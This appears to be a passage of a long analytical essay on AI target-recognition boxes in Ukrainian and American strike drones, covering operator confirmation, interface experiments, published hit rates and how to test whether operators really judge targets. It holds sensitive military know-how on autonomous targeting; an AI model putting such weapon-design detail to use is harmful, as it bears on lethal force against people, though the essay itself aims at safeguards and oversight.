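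### Judging the target before the drone arrives

Often, though, the pilot isn't the first person to judge the target. On Jajcay's team, a navigator watched the drone's video alongside pictures from other aircraft tracking the target, and told the pilot how to reach it. Even in good conditions, the strike came about 15 minutes after the request. The vast majority of sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit.

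For a strike like that, it matters much less that the truck is five pixels tall when the operator clicks, because other people have watched it from closer or for longer. The pilot only has to work out from the picture whether it is the truck the navigator means, not whether it is a military truck. A bend in the road or a plume of smoke may be enough for that.

Sources disagree about how common such checks are. CSIS describes a typical strike as the work of three to six people, including someone who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes the same division of labour in some Ukrainian units, where a reconnaissance operator reports a target and a duty officer orders a separate pilot to attack it. The article presents this as the right model, but an uncommon one that breaks down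 when the fighting speeds up or an unplanned target appears. Both accounts may be right if a commander usually sends the drone out but less often approves the particular object it hits.

Technology could extend the earlier look. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in which a large reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car by itself. A person could study such pictures for as long as they liked. The remaining risk would be that the software matched them to the wrong car.

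An earlier judgment goes out of date, and a truck that was alone 15 minutes ago may have a family beside it now. A second drone overhead largely solves this if its crew can reach the pilot before the lock. The earlier judgment may also have started with a machine-proposed box. *Intelligence reconnaissance*, publicity from the Russian manufacturer ZALA, says the company's reconnaissance drones automatically pick out priority targets and pass them to strike units. An officer who approves one of those targets is in much the same position as an operator who confirms a box, though the officer usually has more time.

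More people and more time don't guarantee a sound judgment. The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, although Coffee or Die Magazine explains that a team of pilots, sensor operators and analysts carries out such strikes. A clear view isn't enough either. Near Kramatorsk in August 2026, a Russian pilot had 15 seconds to look before striking an unarmed young civilian on a bicycle, according to KERO's *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds*. Image quality and viewing time limit what a careful operator can do, but they make no difference when the operator intends to hit a civilian.

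### Which decision the click contains

When an officer has already approved a particular truck and somebody is still watching it, the decision to attack comes before the pilot confirms the box. The first view is right that a person selected the target, but that person was the officer. The critics' argument is much weaker in this case, because the target list contained only that truck before the detector processed any images of the road. The people watching the truck can meet the tracking condition even if the pilot sees only a blur, as long as they can still call the pilot off.

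A pilot who hunts along a road makes the whole decision with the click, using the worst picture anyone in the process will have. The American directive classifies the drone in the same way, but the critics' case is strongest here. If the box appears at a distance where no person could recognise a truck, the operator is trusting the detector. Tracking then fails unless limits on the area provide it.

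Many flights probably begin with an approved target and turn into a hunt for another. The Cove's article cites reports of pilots who couldn't find their assigned target, were running low on battery, and attacked something civilian or ambiguous instead. It suggests that an officer could give the pilot a location and a description before launch, and that any other target would need fresh approval. Under that rule, a pilot who finds the assigned gun gone should ignore the three vehicles the software has boxed nearby, or ask about them, which is a lot to expect with a failing battery and a minute to decide.

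It would help if the pilot could tell an approved target from one the software has only detected. The purple marks in the Azov videos may mark approved targets, but if they show only the software's own match, a hurried pilot could mistake that match for an approval.

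## Whether interface design can keep the judgment with the operator

When developers design the operator's screen, they decide what a purple mark means. They also decide when the boxes appear, what information each box shows, how the operator rejects a box, and what the drone does if the operator does nothing.

A better interface would lead operators to reject more of the wrong boxes while still accepting most of the right ones. The evidence on which designs do this comes from soldiers in virtual reality, students and online volunteers rather than drone crews, and some of it involves tasks unrelated to war, such as choosing a healthier lunch.

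### Whether the operator looks before the box appears

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar one with fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. In the ordinary versions of the task, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the other three, participants had to choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or press a button before they saw the suggestion.

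Participants relied less on wrong suggestions in the versions with a forcing step, though they still followed some that they would have avoided on their own. They gave the worst ratings to the versions that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

The nearest equivalent on a drone would be a screen that holds back its boxes until the operator has looked at the road or asks to see them. An operator who has already judged a vehicle to be a plumber's van can compare that judgment with the box when it appears. But at 25 metres a second, a 30-second wait would use up 750 metres of an 800-metre approach. If the software boxes a truck at 400 metres and the jamming starts at 300, the operator has four seconds, and even a short wait would take most of them.

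Where there is time, making the operator wait before deciding may help more on a drone than it did with the meals, because the picture improves as the drone gets closer. With the narrower lens in the earlier example, a vehicle grows from 7 pixels tall at 800 metres to 11 at 500, and the drone covers that distance in 12 seconds.

Holding back the boxes also gives up their main benefit, which is showing operators what they would have missed. A compromise would be to mark an object's location at once but show the software's label only after the operator has identified the object. That seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tried it with a drone crew.

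Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three different forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A possible reason, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), is that people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort. The review also notes that studies of reliance often ignore task difficulty. Making an operator look longer at a truck that fills only two pixels doesn't make it recognisable.

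Making checking easier may be more useful. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone. On a drone screen, an enlarged view of the boxed object might make checking easier, whereas a sentence explaining why the software classified it as a truck would give the operator more to read.

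### Boxes, highlights, labels and colours

A hard-edged box can draw attention away from everything else, so designers have also tried a soft glow around the object, which did well in early experiments with still images. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022) tested both for the US Army with 40 male soldiers in virtual reality. A figure in uniform walked towards the participant down a street full of civilians, and the participant had to decide from the camouflage whether to shoot or let the figure pass. In separate blocks, the figure had a yellow box, a yellow glow or no mark. The software also wrongly marked three or four civilians at a time.

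The marks did not clearly change how often the soldiers misjudged the figure. With the box, they let the figure come slightly closer before deciding (25 metres, against about 27 with the glow and 28 with no mark). They found the glow more frustrating than no mark, and several said it hurt their eyes, possibly because it flickered. They also had to report civilians who appeared in nearby windows, and there was tentative evidence that the glow made them miss more of those who appeared while they were watching the figure. This is a fairly good reason not to expect much from softer graphics alone. But the figure always appeared in one of four places, so the soldiers hardly needed a mark to find it, and a fainter mark might still help in a cluttered view from the air.

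The content of the mark seems to matter more than its shape. Gardony's boxes and glows didn't indicate whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, and they had little effect on the soldiers' errors. A label such as "tank" makes part of the judgment for the operator. With a neutral mark, the operator has to identify the object, which takes longer and may be impossible at a distance. But an operator who can't name the object in the box may at least notice that they are relying on the software.

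The colour of a marker can also suggest an answer to the operator. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people watched the ground from a simulated quadcopter in virtual reality. A reticle appeared over each object, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not, and participants had two and a half seconds to decide for themselves. The researchers had warned them that the AI was not perfect. In poor light, participants were right about 84% of the time overall but only 43.5% of the time when the colour was wrong, which is worse than chance.

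The experiment didn't test a neutral reticle, so it can't separate the harm caused by the colour from the harm caused by getting the AI's opinion in any form. Its results still make red a poor colour for a box the operator hasn't judged yet. Azov's published clips may already use red for both approved and potential targets. Reserving one colour for locked targets would add no delay and lose no targets.

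### Showing how sure the software is

A detector's confidence score seems useful because an operator could be more suspicious of a box that barely passed the threshold. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested something close to this in a revised version of the street task. In one block, soldiers saw only a box around the approaching figure. In the other two, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box filled up as the software's confidence that the figure was an enemy rose. They used dots because people generally find "eight out of ten" easier to understand than a percentage.

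The estimate made little difference to the overall error rate of the 29 soldiers analysed, but it changed the kind of error they made about figures who started far away in clear camouflage. With only a box, soldiers were reluctant to call these figures enemies, and about 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with about 33% with the dots. Each of these wrong answers amounted to shooting a friendly soldier. Both percentages are uncertain and their ranges overlap. But the researchers had made the estimate less accurate at long range, so the soldiers seem to have relied on it most where it was least reliable. A drone operator deciding whether a distant truck is a target is in much the same position.

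Claims that software has been thoroughly tested can also make people more likely to accept its advice. Kahn and colleagues told some West Point cadets that the adviser had been extensively tested and others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from the "tested" adviser and 4.6% of the time after advice from the one still in testing. Comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and it is generally sensible to trust a tested system more. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so an unearned claim of thorough testing would have the same effect on a careful crew.

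Telling operators accurately about the software's errors seems safer. In the mine-hunting study, people who knew how often the software raised false alarms kept a steadier standard than those who didn't. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that making an aid more transparent helped people use it correctly, while feedback meant to correct their level of trust added nothing. Which information they get also matters. Some rifle-mounted aids query a transponder on another soldier's helmet, and a missing reply may mean an enemy, a civilian or a flat battery. A soldier therefore needs to know how often a missing reply has meant an enemy, as well as how often the device works.

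For a drone, the useful number is the share of boxes that are right on this particular road. In the earlier example, it was 99% near the front and 42% in the populated area. The software can't calculate this from its own scores, so someone in the unit would have to estimate it before the flight, perhaps as "about four boxes in ten are military here". This takes no time during the attack, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the estimate is.

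### One box or several

Showing only the best candidate keeps the screen clear and saves a hurried operator from comparing, say, six trucks. But it also reduces the choice to yes or no and hides whatever the software ranked second. The closest evidence comes from the Tomahawk exercise, in which students made more mistakes when the software ranked the wrong missile first. An intermediate design would show several candidates without highlighting a favourite and leave the operator to compare them.

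The opposite danger is too many boxes. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, had 140 students and online workers click on every tank in pictures of grassland, with no time limit. The software left some tanks unmarked for one group, while for the other it marked every tank but also put tank icons over some houses. The share of correct marks varied from 25% to 100%.

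People whose software missed tanks searched for longer and never did worse than they did without help. People whose software marked houses spent less time on each picture as the false marks increased. They were more than four times as likely to miss a tank, even though every tank was marked, and about twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Distance made all of this worse. Monfort and colleagues suspect that these participants gave up. A tired pilot at the end of a shift may also give up, despite having far better reasons to persevere than a student.

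This matters for any control that lets operators set the detector's threshold. Soldiers who fear missing a threat will be tempted to turn up the sensitivity, and they may not notice the damage, since participants in the two groups reported similar trust in the software. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far users can adjust it. They also suggest that if the software isn't reliable enough at long range, it should mark only nearer targets and leave the operator to search the distance unaided. On a drone, that would lose much of the extra range that makes recognition software attractive.

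Software that withholds low-confidence boxes would also show the operator fewer boxes overall. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people making personal finance decisions received AI advice either every time or only some of the time. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when it was selective, apparently because they found it less tiring to deal with, while those who didn't tended to accept less. Confident pilots might similarly become more willing to accept the few boxes they see.

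That would be good only if the remaining boxes were better. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the experiment can't show whether confident people would also have accepted more bad advice. The participants also knew that the AI chose when to give advice. A drone operator would know this only if the screen had a separate sign for "unsure".

### Accepting, refusing and doing nothing

If a drone attacks when the countdown on a target box runs out, it counts as autonomous under the American directive. If the box expires instead, the drone still needs the operator's click, but the operator may click early for fear of losing the target. Baker's reticle also expired. It turned white after two seconds and vanished half a second later, and late answers counted as misses. The experiment did not include an untimed version, so the effect of the deadline is unknown.

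The cursor's starting position is a less obvious default. If the cursor starts on the software's preferred box, the operator can accept that box with one press but has to move the cursor and then press to choose another target. Starting the cursor away from every box removes this advantage and takes the operator a fraction of a second longer. The effect on drone operators' choices is a guess based on how people generally respond to effort.

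The most obvious safeguard is a second confirmation step. The review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an extra click among the kinds of friction that slow people down at critical points and reduce their reliance on AI. But operators soon press the same button twice out of habit. A different action is more likely to work, such as choosing "military vehicle" or "unsure" before the attack button becomes active. The operator then has to identify the object before deciding to attack it, and has to give an answer that could be wrong. This might take one or two seconds, in which the drone would fly 25 to 50 metres.

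Whether a second person is a stronger check than a second click depends on what that person sees. Baker and colleagues used their participants' answers to simulate teams that decided by majority vote. Teams of eight were right 99% of the time when the reticle had the correct colour, but 42.6% of the time when it had the wrong colour in poor light. That was no better than one person, because the same reticle had misled nearly everyone. A second operator who looks at the same red box therefore adds little, but one who sees the picture without any boxes could add a good deal, if the crew can spare anyone.

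Free designation lets the operator choose targets that the detector hasn't marked. In Monfort's experiment, people could click on unmarked tanks, and this let them make up for the software's failures even when it marked only 9 of 36 tanks, though it took more time and effort. The tanks stood in the open and the participants knew the software was unreliable, so a pilot who has a blurred picture and trusts the detector would probably find fewer of the unmarked targets. Still, the option adds no work when the operator doesn't use it.

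Refusing a proposed box should be at least as easy as accepting it. The Navy's sonar operators had "Accept" and "Reject" buttons for every mark, and they used both. A screen with only an "accept" control makes refusal look like inaction. If the software redraws a refused box in the next frame, the operator has to refuse it repeatedly. A reject button would also record refusals, which matters for testing.

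The operator also needs to be able to abort after confirming a target. In the driving simulator of George and colleagues, one kind of steering gave drivers full control as soon as they turned the wheel with more than slight force, and returned control to the software only after they had let go for a second. With the other kind, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel. Drivers said they felt less in control when the car resisted them and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted to go. A drone could likewise break off its dive at any firm movement of the stick. Nervous pilots would then abort some good strikes by accident, and no pilot could abort a strike after the link had failed.

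The most important default may be what the drone does when it loses its link to the operator. If it breaks off, jamming can stop every attack, which defeats the purpose of locking on to a target. If it continues, the operator's last chance to refuse comes before the jamming starts, and the screen should make this clear.

### What the directive asks of the screen

The Department of Defense directive's interface rules cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so they would apply to an American click-to-confirm drone. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them "transparent feedback on system status", and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. As an example of an understandable interface, the directive describes one that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

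These rules would rule out some bad designs. A screen that uses red for both proposed and locked targets gives poor feedback on status, and so does one that doesn't tell the operator when the drone has stopped receiving commands. Another clause requires confidence that the weapon will complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator again. Software that loses one truck behind trees and finds another would presumably have to ask the operator, or stop if the link were gone.

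But a screen could satisfy all of this and still encourage an operator to accept every proposal. It might show one box, labelled "tank", with the cursor already on it and a message that the drone will attack when the operator presses the button. The operator would understand which action was theirs. The interface rules address whether operators understand the machine, while nearly all the experiments test whether people who understand it well enough still check its advice.

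The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have the training to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, senior officials must also verify that the interface, among other things, has been shown in practice to allow that judgment. Click-to-confirm drones skip that review, so the Pentagon requires the clearest proof that an interface supports human judgment for weapons whose operators might not select targets at all.

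### What slower confirmation costs

Drone crews have a serious objection to most of these safeguards, which is that they take time. A truck can drive under trees while the pilot fills in a second field, and a one-way drone that misses its chance may not have the battery for another. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. The directive also accepts some risk, stating that reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels doesn't mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

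The two Army experiments suggest that haste may greatly increase operators' errors. In the 2024 version, Gardony and colleagues added a running score and a small chance that an enemy would shoot first, and soldiers' average response time fell from 15.7 seconds to 3.3. Soldiers misjudged figures in the clearest camouflage 6.6% of the time in the 2022 experiment and an estimated 27% of the time in the 2024 one. The later task also had a harder side job, different soldiers and a different analysis, so speed can't explain the whole increase. But the increase is too large to ignore when deciding whether operators should have a few more seconds.

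Whether slowing down is worth it depends heavily on where the drone is flying. Suppose operators using a quick screen accept 90% of the right boxes and 60% of the wrong ones. A slower screen cuts the second figure to 20%, but one strike in ten then fails because the target gets away. With the traffic from the earlier example, the results would be:

| | Military vehicles hit | Other vehicles hit |
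|---|---|---|
| Populated area, quick screen | 63 | 57 |
| Populated area, slower screen | 57 | 17 |
| Near the front, quick screen | 1,134 | 6 |
| Near the front, slower screen | 1,021 | 2 |

In the populated area, using the slower screen means forgoing 6 military vehicles to spare 40 others. Near the front, it means forgoing 113 to spare 4. A commander could reasonably require the slower screen over a town and reject it over an empty battlefield, and a unit that had to use one setting everywhere would have a very poor setting for one of these places.

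The table leaves out surrendering soldiers, some of whom an operator could spare by looking longer, if the picture were good enough. So the objection from speed is strongest for vehicles on roads that civilians have left, and much weaker for people on foot.

The usual argument for a slower screen is that a click made without thought protects no one, which is true when the operator accepts every box. But this justifies a slower screen only if the extra seconds make operators refuse wrong boxes, and the psychiatric experiment shows that a forcing step can fail to do so. An army therefore has to test whether its own screen makes operators refuse wrong boxes.

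### Logging refusals and planting wrong boxes

A record of strikes is of little use for judging whether operators are using their own judgment, because it contains only the boxes they accepted. The software would also have to log each refusal and how long each box was on the screen, along with details that help investigators trace a strike, such as the detector's version. A crew that accepts nearly every box within half a second is probably not checking them. If a crew refuses some, somebody has to check the refusals against the footage, though even a small random sample would help.

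Logs from the front contain so few wrong boxes that trainers would have to plant some in recorded footage, on a civilian van, a wreck or a tractor. They could also remove the boxes from a few real targets to see whether free designation works.

The planted boxes should be rare, so that crews don't become more careful than usual. If one box in 50 is a plant, 20 operators who each view 100 boxes will see 40 plants between them. Suppose they accept 10. The estimated acceptance rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 40%, which is too wide a range to tell a good screen from a mediocre one. With ten times as many plants, the range would shrink to about 21% to 29%, though it would be somewhat wider in practice because operators differ. To collect that many responses while keeping plants rare, the test would have to run through months of ordinary training, which an army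 could do but a small company selling drones would find difficult.

Trainers could compare two screens by assigning crews to them at random, showing both groups the same footage, and measuring how long they took and what they accepted. Asking crews which screen they prefer would be a poor substitute, because Buçinca's participants disliked the versions that helped them. In Baker's experiment, even answers given with very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time when the reticle had the wrong colour.

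The Pentagon could do this work at its Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. According to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), it set up the center in 2023 to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and machines interact. The directive already calls for realistic tests, data collection after a system's first operational tests, and new tests when the software changes, but it doesn't mention refusals or planted errors. A new version of the detector can change how often its boxes are wrong without changing how the screen looks, so crews would need retesting after each major update.

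## Whether proposed boxes lead to better target choices

Published hit rates for these drones measure how often a drone reached the object somebody had chosen, so they don't show whether proposed boxes lead to better choices. People who build and fly the drones often defend the software by saying that AI-guided drones hit their targets several times as often as drones flown by hand. That may well be true, but the improvement comes from the lock, which works the same way whether the operator or the detector found the target.

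### The published hit rates

The best-known estimate, Kateryna Bondar's in the 2025 CSIS study, puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% with it. It is an informed estimate based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. A 75% success rate would be 1.5 to 2.5 times theirs.

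Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* also quotes Bondar's finding that crews often need only one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is largely the hit-rate estimate in another form, so it adds little separate evidence. A drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts per hit on average, and one that hits 75% of the time needs 1.3.

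The other figures come from companies. One of them, The Fourth Law, claims its module produces up to four times as many hits. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", which seems a reason to treat the company's numbers with some care.

Ryan Tseng, the president of the American company Shield AI, claims a hit rate of 75% or higher in real conflicts for munitions that use its Hivemind software, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. The claim is mainly about overcoming jamming, since Shield AI says Hivemind can fly without satellite navigation or a radio link. In the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, Tseng advised buyers to ask rival companies for records of their last ten missions in Ukraine. Buyers could reasonably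 ask Shield AI for the same records, which would show what its munitions hit as well as how often.

C. J. Chivers's New York Times investigation, *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), attributes the Bumblebee's "over 70-percent direct-hit rate via autonomous terminal guidance" to a sales pamphlet. The Bumblebee, the drone that struck a warehouse wall in the example near the start, comes from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that the venture is now called Perennial Autonomy. DroneXL states the hit rate as fact at the top of its summary and mentions the pamphlet only further down.

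### What counts as a hit

These rates may not all count the same flights. The pamphlet's wording suggests that its 70% covers only flights in which the guidance took over, whereas the operators' 10 to 15% covers whole missions, including those that jammers ended on the way. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before they reach the target area, locks the other 60 onto targets and hits with 45. Its hit rate is 75% per lock but 45% per launch.

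The flights also differ in difficulty. *Ukranian Drones* reports that Bumblebees flew only by day because they had no night cameras, that they went to some of Ukraine's best-managed units, and that crews saved them for important missions. Good crews flying in daylight would probably have beaten the average with any drone.

The hit rate that guided drones are compared against also changes. Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, said in Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing. If jamming makes hand-flown drones hit less often, the advantage of guided drones grows even if their software stays the same.

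A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. This is compatible with Bondar's estimate if the software does worse than a skilled pilot with a clear picture but better than a pilot who has lost the picture. Most of the gain would then come from keeping the drone on course after the video fails.

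A drone that hits its target may still achieve little. Crews expect a guided drone to land within what CSIS calls a "reasonable impact radius", which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weak point. The Bumblebee hit the intended warehouse, but it remained unclear whether the strike had harmed anyone inside.

### Reaching a target and choosing it

The CSIS study describes this kind of navigation as guiding the drone through its final approach once the operator has confirmed the target. It attributes failed strikes to four causes: pilots' mistakes under pressure, jamming, terrain that blocks the signal, and moving targets. Choosing the wrong object is not one of the causes, so a strike that hits a farmer's truck the operator confirmed would count as a success.

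Chivers watched a test in which a pilot for NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance module, chased a car across farmland with an unarmed drone. When the pilot turned the drone toward the van where the team was sitting, the cursor briefly offered a lock on the pilot. The software would presumably have steered the drone toward the van just as it would have toward the car.

Two numbers are needed to describe how well a drone unit does. Let h be the chance that a drone reaches the object its operator chose, and c the share of chosen objects that are lawful military targets. Then, per flight,

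right targets hit = h × c, and wrong targets hit = h × (1 − c).

The published rates estimate h. The values of c in the table are invented, except for 77%, which comes from the earlier example of a careful operator in a populated area.

| Per 100 flights | Objects hit | Military targets hit | Others hit | Others per 100 military targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand, 95% of choices right | 15 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
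| Lock, 95% of choices right | 75 | 71 | 4 | 5 |
| Lock, boxes lower right choices to 77% | 75 | 58 | 17 | 30 |
| Lock, boxes raise right choices to 99% | 75 | 74 | 1 | 1 |

The last three rows have the same hit rate, so a company could advertise 75% for any of them. The lock multiplies wrong hits by the same factor as right ones. If an army flies drones until it has destroyed a fixed number of military targets, the lock doesn't change the number of wrong hits, which depends only on c. If it flies as many drones as it can build, the lock alone produces five times as many wrong hits.

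The lock may protect civilians in ways this calculation leaves out. A drone that misses its target can hit something else, and better guidance makes that rarer. A pilot who no longer has to fly the last stretch by hand can also study the picture more closely, and a crew that needs one drone instead of eight can more easily pass up a doubtful target. But the lock also lets crews commit from farther away, where they see less. The hit rate doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

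Even without AI, armies have confused the success rate of their operations with the share of the dead who were intended targets. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* describes a five-month American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in which drones and other aircraft killed 155 people, only 19 of them intended targets. Officials divided those 19 by the number of operations and calculated a success rate of 70%, though almost nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets. The military classified the others as enemies killed in action, so its records did not show how many were civilians.

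### Claims that the software chooses better

The strongest evidence that boxes improve target choice is that they show operators some good targets they would otherwise have missed. Bumblebee pilots told Chivers that green squares often appeared on soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilots could spot them. Crews have little reason to invent this, and it fits the cueing experiments, but it doesn't show how many bad targets the boxes also add.

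CSIS's claim that recognition software can see through decoys and camouflage is harder to weigh. In the same study, CSIS lists decoys, such as inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, among the software's most pressing challenges and says they confuse both algorithms and human operators. Both statements may be true of different decoys at different times, but CSIS gives no figures for how many decoys the software or people catch.

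Some of the improvement may come from better cameras. CSIS describes a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio with a thermal camera that lets operators tell whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. This helps an operator avoid wasting a drone on an abandoned vehicle, whether or not software proposes a target box.

Software also spares tired operators some of the searching, but that doesn't necessarily improve their choices. The Navy's sonar operators were no better at telling targets from other objects with the software's marks than without them.

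The software also doesn't always identify whose vehicle it has found. Michael Boyle, a Rutgers University professor and author of a book on drone warfare, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that manufacturers often call their drones safe because the software can distinguish friendly troops and civilians from the enemy. He said anecdotal information from the United States and Ukraine shows this isn't always so. Anecdotes can't establish an error rate, and the manufacturers haven't published one.

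The danger of hitting friendly vehicles is greatest where the two armies' positions are mixed together, and both still use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Sergey Sumlenny warned Bild that fully automatic strikes could hit friendly equipment, and a pilot who accepts every box would run much the same risk. Destroying a friendly vehicle would still raise the unit's hit rate.

### When people and AI do better together

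Researchers have measured the accuracy of people, AI and the two together on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in click-to-confirm.

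The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which an AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
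| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. A rough calculation supports this. If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People using the AI came close to that figure on the birds but fell 19 points short on the reviews.

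Confirming a target box involves two judgments, and the software may be better at one and the operator at the other. The software may well be better at recognising a grey smudge a kilometre away as a truck, in which case the operator's doubts could lower accuracy. The operator is better at knowing whether the truck belongs to the enemy and whether the people beside it are civilians, so on those questions the two together should do better than either alone. This is only a reasonable guess, because it extrapolates to weapons from findings about hotel reviews and birds.

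The better of the crew alone and the software alone is arguably the wrong standard for a weapon. If law or ethics rules out letting the software decide by itself, its solo score doesn't matter, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing with people alone makes sense in such cases. By that standard, boxes would probably help. But an overall accuracy score usually counts a missed truck and a struck family as one error each, so a crew could score higher with boxes and still kill more civilians.

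The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, updated the work in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The 420 papers, nearly all new, cover generative AI, which produces text and images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone. A detector that draws boxes is closer to the systems in the 2024 analysis, but the 2026 analysis makes it harder to argue that stronger AI alone would solve the problem.

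The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. By 2024, only three experiments had tried a planned split, too few to show a clear gain. On a drone, a neutral mark that leaves the operator to identify the object would be one such split. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the update doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the better results, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

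### The record that would settle it

To find out whether proposed boxes lead to better choices, an army would have to compare what drones hit when the operator accepted a box with what they hit when the operator used free designation. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Much of the data needed to answer this question probably exists. Several pilots told Chivers that developers logged and analysed data from the Bumblebee's combat flights. Another drone livestreamed the strike on the warehouse, and such footage can show what a drone hit. Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* describes OCHI, a Ukrainian system that had collected two million hours of video from drone crews and was adding more than six terabytes a day.

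Analysts would have to identify each object from the footage without knowing how the operator had chosen it, and sort the hits into enemy equipment, friendly equipment, civilian objects, decoys and wrecks. They would also need to record what else was on the road, because hitting an empty truck while a rocket launcher drives past is a lawful but poor choice. They would need to include flights that ended without an attack, since not attacking is sometimes a good choice.

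Comparing the two groups directly could still mislead, because crews may use boxes mostly at long range or in fog, where anyone would make more mistakes, and free designation mostly for targets that reconnaissance has already confirmed. The analysts would have to compare flights over similar ground, at similar distances and in similar weather. Switching the boxes off on randomly chosen flights would be a fairer test. The unit would miss a few targets, but the crews already designate some targets without boxes.

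The rarer wrong choices are, the more strikes are needed to compare the two methods. If 5% of freely designated strikes and 10% of box-confirmed ones hit the wrong thing, about 435 identified strikes of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 2%, as they might be on a stretch of front that civilians have left, about 2,300 of each would be needed. Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, and their pilots report thousands more since, so one type of drone might supply enough strikes.

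## Whether the click still holds anything back

If proposed boxes turned out to lead to good choices, an army might ask why it needs an operator to accept them. Software that finds several vehicles, ranks them and steers into one already does everything a strike requires except give the order. Letting it strike without confirmation may take little more than changing a setting, so the click remains on such a drone only because somebody decided to keep it.

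### Drones that could attack without a click

Anduril, an American defence company, makes a family of drones called Altius that can recognise targets, track them and carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having a supervising "operator on the loop". But Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius finds a potential target, an operator must decide whether to attack or abort. Just Security attributes this requirement to a mix of system design and operating procedure.

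A unit that wanted to skip the operator's decision would need new software if the existing software cannot attack without that decision, but only an order if procedure alone requires it. According to Just Security, some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

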